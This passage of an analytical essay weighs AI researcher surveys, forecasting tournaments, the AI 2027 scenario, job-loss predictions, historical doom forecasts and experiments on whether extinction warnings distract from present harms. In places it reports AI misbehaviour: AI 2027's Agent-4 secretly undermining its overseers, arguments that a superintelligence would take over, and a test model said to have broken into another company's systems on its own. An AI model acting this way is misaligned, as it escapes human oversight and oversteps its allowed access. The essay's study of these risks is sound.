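Since 85% of those invited in 2023 didn't reply, the respondents could have been unusually worried. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspected that junior people were more likely to answer. She also pointed out that the team had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Seniority made little difference to the answers on extremely bad outcomes. The missing conferences are a real gap, though researchers also publish many ethics papers at the general ones.

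AI Impacts has a better defence against the charge that worried people inflated the figures. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and such people are unlikely to have joined a survey to raise the alarm. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few unconcerned people could have quit after seeing the questions. Some bias surely remains, because women and people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often than average. These two biases at least partly offset each other, since women expected less extreme outcomes while those who had studied in Asia gave higher figures for extinction.

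A more awkward problem is that researchers who answer "5%" may not mean it literally. In a related study by Karger and others, college graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk nearly a million times lower when they were first shown the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace thinks this effect would be small among AI researchers because they are used to numbers, and argues that someone who believed the risk was minuscule would have typed 0 or 1, not 5. She also notes that those who had thought most about the subject gave somewhat higher figures. These replies are reasonable, but nobody seems to have tested AI researchers with the same examples and answer format.

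Grace acknowledges as a weakness that the survey's questions combined human extinction with permanent disempowerment, and several respondents wrote that they had something other than extinction in mind. The survey therefore doesn't measure how likely researchers think extinction alone is, and that figure is probably lower than the one newspapers printed.

### Three per cent

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as prophets and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. The team, at University College London, collected the names of people who had posted AI papers on arXiv since 2020 and emailed 99,516 of them in the summer of 2024. The final sample had 4,260 people from 92 countries, most of them in universities.

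The London team reports a 7.6% response rate for its survey, counting everyone who started it. Grace puts the rate at 4%, counting only those in the final sample. Both figures are well below the response rate for Grace's own survey, and the London team did not pay participants.

The survey included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it. Ananya Karanam categorized most of the answers by hand after software proved unhelpful. The team ended up with 51 categories and assigned up to three to each answer.

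| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified safety fears | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk came sixteenth, behind hype, bias and privacy, but its rank depends on how finely the coders divided the answers. Together, the related categories of existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment account for up to 12% of answers, slightly more than malicious use alone. That total may count some answers more than once, because an answer could have several codes, and not everyone who mentioned alignment was thinking of catastrophe. Worries about how people use AI can be grouped too, and nearly a quarter of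 answers concerned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Karanam cautions that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

#### How both results can be true

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will end in extinction or something like it, and is sure that criminals and propagandists will misuse AI because they already do. If Grace asks her for the probability of extinction, she answers 5%, but if the London team asks what worries her most, she may well name misuse. If every researcher answered this way, the first survey would have a median of 5% and the second would find nobody who named existential risk.

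The AI Impacts survey gives good evidence that many researchers do think this way. It asked 1,345 of its respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. False information, such as deepfakes, came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. For dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, the figure was 73%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came only seventh. Critics accuse this survey of exaggerating the risk of an apocalypse, but its respondents ranked their concerns in much the same order as those in the survey the critics prefer.

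One in ten of Grace's respondents gave at least a 25% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, and it is odd to believe that and worry more about something else. Perhaps these people ended up in the neighbouring categories, or perhaps they weren't very confident in their estimates. Similarly, most American voters who think AI will probably kill everyone don't list it as an important issue.

O'Donovan and colleagues call their result a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks, and urge policymakers to work on harms that are already of clear concern. The survey supports the first point if it is about which risks researchers think about, but it doesn't show that existential risk deserves a low priority. In expected deaths, a 5% chance of losing everyone alive equals the certain loss of about 400 million people, so a researcher who trusted the 5% estimate could reasonably put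 existential risk first even if few colleagues did.

#### Other surveys of the field

The earlier surveys that Grace and colleagues review also gave mixed results. In 2019, the median machine-learning researcher put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 2%. In 2022, 36% of computational linguistics researchers who answered another survey thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In 2023, 72% of 216 computer science professors were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end", and 17% were pessimistic.

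Part of the disagreement may come from what people have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least concerned about catastrophe. Advocates conclude that the arguments persuade people who study them, but people who already find the danger plausible are also more likely to read about it. A single survey can't separate the two effects.

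### The tournament of 2022

AI researchers may be poor judges of the future, so the Forecasting Research Institute compared subject experts with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months of 2022 estimating the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other causes. Over four stages, the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the forecasters' skill would bring the two groups to a common answer.

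The experts and superforecasters stayed far apart. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary of the institute's results, the experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6% and the superforecasters put it at 1%. They differed most on AI. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Specialists in nuclear and biological risk said 2%, while a small group who study existential risk in general said 4.75%.

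The organisers made more progress ruling out explanations for the gap than finding one. Participants had months to argue and were rewarded for persuading each other, yet few changed their minds, so the gap wasn't simply due to the two sides not knowing each other's reasons. Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of the risk. This slightly favours the sceptics, but people can predict others' forecasts well and still be wrong about the risk.

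The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also found that the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. On AI progress, the superforecasters were further off. The main reason for preferring their 0.38% estimate was their better record, which didn't hold up in this tournament. But predicting test scores three years ahead is very different from predicting extinction by 2100, so the results don't show that the experts' extinction estimate is better either. The two groups may disagree because they start from different places. Starting from humanity's long record of survival leads to a low estimate, but that record is less reassuring to someone who starts from the argument about losing control.

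### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

The same institute now surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters every month for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The early results are easy to misread. The institute asked experts to forecast what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average answer was 23%. It first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected the text after readers complained, according to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

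The latest figures on catastrophe, from May and June 2026, are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Panel members estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. They gave estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030.

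| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the risk as about five times higher with rapid progress. That fits the estimates for the two later dates, but the risk by 2030 is more than twelve times higher, though from a tiny base. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two thirds of catastrophic risk this century to AI. Much of the disagreement between experts about danger may therefore come from disagreement about how capable AI will become.

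Superforecasters are no longer less worried than experts about AI disasters short of extinction. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of AI's importance have also become almost identical. They could still disagree about extinction, since expecting AI to transform society doesn't require expecting it to kill everyone. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

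A second panel gave figures that look far more alarming. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk for the following five years. Assuming governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. The figure for competition between developers, also among the most severe risks, was 16.6%.

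That 21.5% is more than 20 times the first panel's estimate for 2030, even with rapid progress. The panels contain different people, and Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few high answers can pull up. But the definitions of catastrophe also differ enormously. The first panel's threshold was more than 10% of humanity, or over 800 million people, whereas the Delphi experts could count a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or lasting damage to something like democracy. The first panel used the same $100 billion as a threshold for its smaller disasters.

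Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to imagine, and that a small change in the thresholds could move a risk across the 10% line. Five risks stayed above that line even if people were assumed to take practical steps to reduce them. Two of the five, environmental harm and inequality combined with unemployment, could each cost $100 billion without killing anyone.

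## The pessimistic forecasts and how they have fared

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament argued for months about extinction and hardly changed their minds. Events could settle more than argument did, but only where someone has made a prediction that events can contradict. Readers can check a dated scenario every few months because it gives dates for the events it predicts. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at just over 10% still expects humanity to survive those ten years, so survival would barely count against the estimate. The claim that superintelligence would kill everyone if anybody built it has no date, and only building it would test it fully.

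### AI 2027

The best-known scenario with specific dates is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In 2025 it sells AI agents that are impressive but unreliable. It then concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than human researchers could manage alone. In mid-2026 the Chinese government starts to merge the country's AI projects, and its spies plan to steal OpenBrain's best model. By January 2027 AI has tripled the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. During that year the systems go from doing most of an engineer's job to outperforming people at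 everything. Later in the story, a version called Agent-4 quietly undermines its overseers while it prepares to shape its successor.

*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In the more hopeful one, people slow AI development in time. Even if AI does as it is told, the authors expect power to end up with at most a few dozen technology bosses and American officials, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

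The title of *AI 2027* misled many readers. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, ranged from 2028 to 2032. The medians were later because AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but not decades before it. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that the authors chose what they thought most likely for the main developments, then filled in details that they knew were individually improbable. It is therefore fairer to judge the scenario on the overall course and speed of events than on individual details.

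#### The changing dates

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had moved back his forecast for the destruction of humanity. The Irish Examiner compared the old date of 2027 for AI that codes by itself with a new one in the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected that journalists had compared an old modal year with a new median, and had mistaken Lifland's settings on the group's website for Kokotajlo's views. The complaint is fair, though the group could expect people to hold it to 2027 after putting that year in its title.

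The table gives each man's median date for AGI, which they now define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
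| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The last row is approximate, because the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only that both medians had come forward by about a year and a half. Over the winter, coding agents had improved faster than the project expected. The project brought its dates forward slightly again in August.

Kokotajlo's median forecast moved about two and a half years later after he published the scenario, but more than half of that shift had reversed by April. Both changes are small compared with earlier ones. In 2021 Lifland expected AGI in about 2060. A year later he admitted that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a broad academic exam.

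In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That date is a proposal rather than a revised forecast. Rodriguez and Cox describe the plan as what the group thinks should happen, with the United States and China agreeing to a verified slowdown. The group's forecasts now assume that development proceeds as fast as technically feasible. This makes them clearer, but if governments did slow AI down, nobody could tell whether the forecast dates had been right.

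#### The authors' own grades

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of progress in the scenario took about 18 months in reality. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%. The table also includes one result from August.

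| | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China merges its AI projects | from mid-2026 | no sign by August 2026 |

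The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate of AI progress to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace. The forecasters had also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the missed programming score, so the higher figure doesn't prove that AI had caught up with the forecast. They conceded that the part about China was mostly wrong and that their biggest error was about public attention to AI, which had not grown at all in the survey they had chosen.

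*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment written in the autumn of 2025, judged the world to be only about a month behind the forecast. This was more favorable than the forecasters' own assessment, even though authors who grade themselves may be lenient.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of task they can complete at a given success rate, based on how long a skilled person would take. On a central version of the scenario's path, AI would complete coding tasks of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, with 80% success by the end of 2026. METR reported in November 2026 that public models had reached up to 27 hours on its newer, harder tasks, with only 50% success.

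The tests differ, and companies have stronger models that they haven't released. But even if one ignores the stricter success rate, going from 27 hours to 120 takes a little over two doublings. METR finds that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, so public models would need roughly eight more months to reach 120 hours.

The delay matters most for research, because the scenario's sudden leap depends on AI improving AI. In the scenario, AI makes the leading company's software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI had doubled the speed of coding. Research as a whole must have sped up less, since programmers who finish sooner still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

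Being a third too fast is a good result for such a detailed forecast about a quickly changing technology. But the forecasters have so far graded only their predictions about revenue, test scores and rivalry between companies. Those results don't bear on whether a superhuman AI would turn against people, which is the part that makes the story frightening.

### Forecasters who were too slow

Most other forecasters instead underestimated how fast AI would improve. Mathematics contests surprised them most. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's review of its 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. A year later, AFP reported that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had achieved perfect scores, as had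 only seven of the 666 human contestants.

Forecasters did better once they had seen ChatGPT and its successors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews forecasts that 421 people made around the start of 2025 about where AI would stand by the end of the year. Half of this pessimistic group expected machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters gave a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction.

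| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Programming (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
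| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecasts were close for research problems and mathematics, too high for programming, and too low for hacking and computer use. Revenue reached almost twice the forecast. The survey had given forecasters an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI estimates that correcting it would have closed only part of the gap. OpenAI raised its rating for the risk that its models would help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons from medium to high, which forecasters had given a 30% chance of happening.

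Their one large overestimate was of public concern, which is also what *AI 2027* got most wrong. People who worry about AI a lot seem to expect everyone else to start worrying soon.

Forecasters kept underestimating the pace of AI progress in 2026. Until April, Kokotajlo and Lifland thought time horizons were doubling every five and a half months. They then shortened their estimate to about four months, and METR's November figure is shorter still.

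Some bold forecasts, however, have fared badly. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected secret algorithms to give American companies a lasting lead. A two-year scorecard of the essay marks this wrong, because Chinese models that anyone can download were three to six months behind. It also finds revenue well below his projection and leaves his prediction of AGI by 2027 open. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is now only weeks away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned this into a testable claim and gave it about a 6% chance, although Redwood itself works on the danger of AI escaping control.

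This record undermines the common objection that the pessimists have always exaggerated the speed of progress. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, but the sceptical superforecasters of 2022 underestimated progress by much more. As with the 2022 tournament, however, accurate forecasts of test scores provide little support for anyone's claims about extinction.

### Jobs

Warnings about job losses are easier to check, because governments count jobs every month. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push American unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years.

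In November 2026 unemployment was 4.0%. Amodei's five-year forecast runs until 2030, so it could still prove right, but there is no sign yet of anything on the scale he predicted. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune. This averages about 5,000 a month, compared with well over a million layoffs nationwide in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimated that employment in construction tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend.

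Neither figure measures AI's effect very well. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or stop hiring without announcing it. A stop in hiring hurts people who never got a first job, and the evidence on them is more worrying. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total employment in those occupations hadn't noticeably dropped.

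Statistics Canada, by contrast, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Young Canadians were also finding fewer openings in jobs that AI hardly affects, which suggests a generally weak job market for beginners. American hiring had also stalled by November, and payrolls shrank by 6,000, so some of the weakness there may have nothing to do with AI.

*AI 2027* made a milder prediction about jobs than Amodei did, and so far a more accurate one. It described AI taking some jobs and creating others in late 2026, with turmoil for junior programmers and good pay for people who could manage teams of AIs.

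Sceptics point out that people have feared mass unemployment from machines since the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed looms in the 1810s. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* that automation creates more jobs than it destroys and makes people richer. In a famous example of such fears from 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists and struggle to find enough of them.

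Lewis's history is a good reason to doubt that unemployment will soar in the next year or two, but it is a weaker guide to what would happen if machines could do nearly everything. Displaced weavers found other work because looms couldn't do everything, while Amodei warns about AI that could learn the new jobs too.

### What a safe decade would prove

Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Hubinger called the risk from today's models low, but he is worried about future systems that improve themselves.

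Weather forecasters can test their 10% forecasts by checking whether it rains on about ten of every hundred days to which they gave that chance. Nobody can test a forecast about a particular decade this way, because the decade happens only once, and a single outcome is little evidence of whether the probability was right.

Imagine someone who can't decide whether the chance of catastrophe is 10% per decade or 0.1%, and who gives each view a probability of 50%. Ten years then pass without a catastrophe. Someone with the first view would have expected this with a probability of 90%, and someone with the second with a probability of 99.9%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability of the first view:

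(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 0.474

The undecided person's probability for the first view has fallen from 50% to about 47%. It would still be about 26% after a century of safety, and would reach 10% only after about 210 years. Humanity's survival to 2036 would therefore not refute Hubinger.

Survival does count heavily against more extreme forecasts. If the alarming view had been a 90% chance per decade, one safe decade would cut the probability that this view is correct from 50% to about 9%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives the range of stated odds as "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher", so the forecasts at the top of that range will be tested much sooner than Hubinger's.

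The calculation assumes that every decade is equally dangerous, which no pessimist believes. The undecided person would learn even less than the formula suggests from ten years in which nobody builds a superintelligence, and far more from ten years in which people build one and keep control of it. Hubinger also gave a reason for his number, writing that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Researchers can check that reason long before the decade is over, and he ought to lower his estimate if someone finds a convincing plan.

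### If anyone builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on this problem longer than any other group, avoid dates and percentages. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and today's level of understanding would kill everyone.

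Yudkowsky and Soares first argue that superintelligent AI is possible. In Lawfare's summary, AI could take over and speed up AI research, and no law of physics keeps silicon minds below human ones. Engineers don't write a modern AI's goals line by line, but train a huge network until it behaves well, without being able to see why it does so. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the resulting AI will have aims that only resemble the intended ones, much as evolution shaped people to reproduce, yet people use contraception. A weak system with slightly wrong aims would be a nuisance, but they argue that nobody could stop a superintelligent one, as in Bostrom's example of the giant calculator, and that nobody could learn from the first serious failure because it would be fatal.

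Nothing that happens before someone builds a superintelligence can refute the conclusion. The company Mechanize complains about this in an essay reproduced in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. Mechanize has an interest in the matter, since it says critics claim its work will destroy the world, but its complaint is accurate about the conclusion. The complaint doesn't show that the conclusion is false. Nobody could have safely tested whether an all-out nuclear war would end civilisation, but it was still sensible to think about it beforehand.

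The steps of the argument are easier to test than the conclusion. The argument would be much weaker if researchers learned to read a model's aims directly, or if training methods that worked on weak systems kept working on much stronger ones. Recent evidence is mixed. In July 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing broke into another AI company's systems on its own, as one would expect if training doesn't reliably produce the behaviour engineers want. But people noticed, and the company disclosed it. Failures of weak systems can thus serve as warnings, though Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence would not let itself be caught.

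Many people share the pessimistic forecasters' worry but not their certainty. According to *More Was Possible*, a critical review in Asterisk, AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world, but they disagree more about whether people would then die out. The reviewer thinks such differences matter because they lead to different policies.

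Yudkowsky also once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", as Shariatmadari (2025) recalls in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*. This failed prediction is a good reason to give his confidence less weight, but it doesn't address the argument. Shariatmadari says that a serial doom-monger can "still be right".

### Earlier predictions of doom

The failed nanotechnology prediction is one of a long series of failed predictions. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor traces popular fears that technology would destroy civilisation back to the end of the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that bombers would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Bombers were used in that war, which killed about 7% of Europe's people, but civilisation survived. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich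 predicted mass starvation within a decade.

Landau-Taylor finds the same sequence each time. Thinkers show that a disaster is possible in principle. Some of them then vividly describe it happening soon, on much weaker grounds, and their caveats disappear as journalists and activists repeat the story. The public waits for 20 or 30 years and loses interest. He thinks AI fits the pattern. *AI 2027* illustrates how caveats get lost, since its authors had to explain afterwards that they hadn't predicted 2027.

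Ehrlich was simply wrong. He wrote that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, so the work of farmers and plant breeders in raising harvests doesn't excuse his prediction. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study that often appears beside his book, is harder to judge. Landau-Taylor points out that metals and fuels are more plentiful now than they were then, but the study's main computer projection put the collapse in the twenty-first century, so it isn't overdue.

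People prevented other predicted disasters by acting on the warnings, which can make those warnings look false afterwards. Smog, acid rain and the thinning of the ozone layer were real dangers. Landau-Taylor credits industry with solving them, but also notes that most rich countries made factories clean up. Under an international treaty, manufacturers replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Shariatmadari lists the millennium bug among the predictions that proved wrong, but programmers had spent years correcting the software, and people still argue about how bad it would have been otherwise.

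At least one forecast on the sceptics' lists of failures may have been nearly right. Lewis mocks a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, on the grounds that covid-19 killed seven million. But that figure includes only officially reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths by the end of 2021, and some later estimates exceed 20 million.

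The sceptics also disagree about the most important case, nuclear weapons. Lewis calls them the only technology that has ever posed an existential risk, and says that dismantling warheads reduced that risk. Landau-Taylor thinks that even a nuclear war that killed 100 million people would have been one more terrible war from which the survivors rebuilt. On Lewis's view, the closest precedent for AI is a real danger that governments partly brought under control, whereas on Landau-Taylor's it is another false alarm.

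We can't calculate a base rate from these examples, because nobody picked them at random. Critics of the pessimists collect alarms that came to nothing, while Yudkowsky and Soares collect dangers that people played down, such as leaded petrol and Chernobyl. Any list of past extinction predictions will also contain only failures, since nobody would be left to record a success. The failed predictions of famine and collapse are better evidence, because people would have lived to confirm them. They suggest that experts who foresee a catastrophe within a decade or two tend to be overconfident.

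How far this applies to AI depends on which features of the old cases made the forecasts fail. Ehrlich foresaw a shortage, and shortages raise prices, which gives people a reason to grow more or find substitutes. Danger from AI would come from the technology working too well, and companies profit from making it more powerful. Ehrlich also underestimated what technology would do, as most AI forecasters have. But the AI pessimists, like Ehrlich, rely on a long chain of reasoning about something that has never happened, and they may be overlooking remedies not yet invented. Landau-Taylor accepts that technology's power to destroy keeps growing and that each new prediction should be examined on its technical merits. By his rule of 20 or 30 years, the public fear of AI that began with ChatGPT would not fade until the 2040s.

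## Experiments on what warnings do to an audience

Warnings about AI can affect the people who hear them whether or not the forecasts behind them come true. Critics argue that talk of extinction is a harmful distraction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) defines this argument as the claim that a focus on hypothetical catastrophes diverts attention and resources from the harm that current AI systems already do.

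Critics who say that warnings of extinction distract from harms such as bias and job loss could mean that they distract ordinary people, or that they distract the editors, foundations and legislators who decide what to print, fund and debate. The effect on ordinary people is much easier to test. Researchers can show some people the warnings and others nothing, then ask everyone about the other harms. If the critics are right, those who saw the warnings should take these harms less seriously.

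### Three experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi ran this test three times for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. They found all 10,800 participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up for research studies, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

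One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about its immediate risks, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT rewrote them in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they rated how capable AI was of causing each. Hoes and Gilardi decided that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so in May they asked separately about its likelihood within ten years and its impact if it happened. In June they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

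The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. This is a small shift, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point. On a ten-point version of the question in June, ratings rose by 0.31 points, which could be due to chance.

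The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of *immediate* harms. The last column gives the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
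| AI's capability of causing them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If talk of extinction distracted people from AI's other dangers, these changes should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, and the only one that is statistically significant at the 0.05 level is an increase. If anything, people who have just read that AI is dangerous in one way seem slightly more willing to believe it is dangerous in others.

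The fall of 0.42 in May is the exception, and it only just missed the threshold. It would have been real evidence of distraction if it had been replicated, but the June experiment found a slight rise. That experiment had a larger sample, and each person rated every statement instead of one picked at random, so the May result was probably a fluke. Hoes and Gilardi are right to claim only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, because experiments like these could miss a very small effect.

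Concern about immediate harms also stayed high. Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. Oddly, they rated the impact of the two about the same, though human extinction would be far worse than biased software. Perhaps they had something milder than extinction in mind, or had rated immediate harms so high that the scale left little room above them. The conclusion that people worry more about present harms therefore depends on what they think will happen rather than on what they think would be worst.

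### Newspapers, grants and legislation

Hoes and Gilardi's participants could rate every risk highly, but an editor has only one front page and a foundation has a limited budget. The participants also read five headlines once, whereas a legislator may hear the same warning for years. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open whether warnings divert funding or regulators' attention.

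In late 2023, someone who worked in AI governance tried to check the effect on institutions by looking at new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants, and published the results in a forum post. The writer was closer to the AI safety camp than to its critics.

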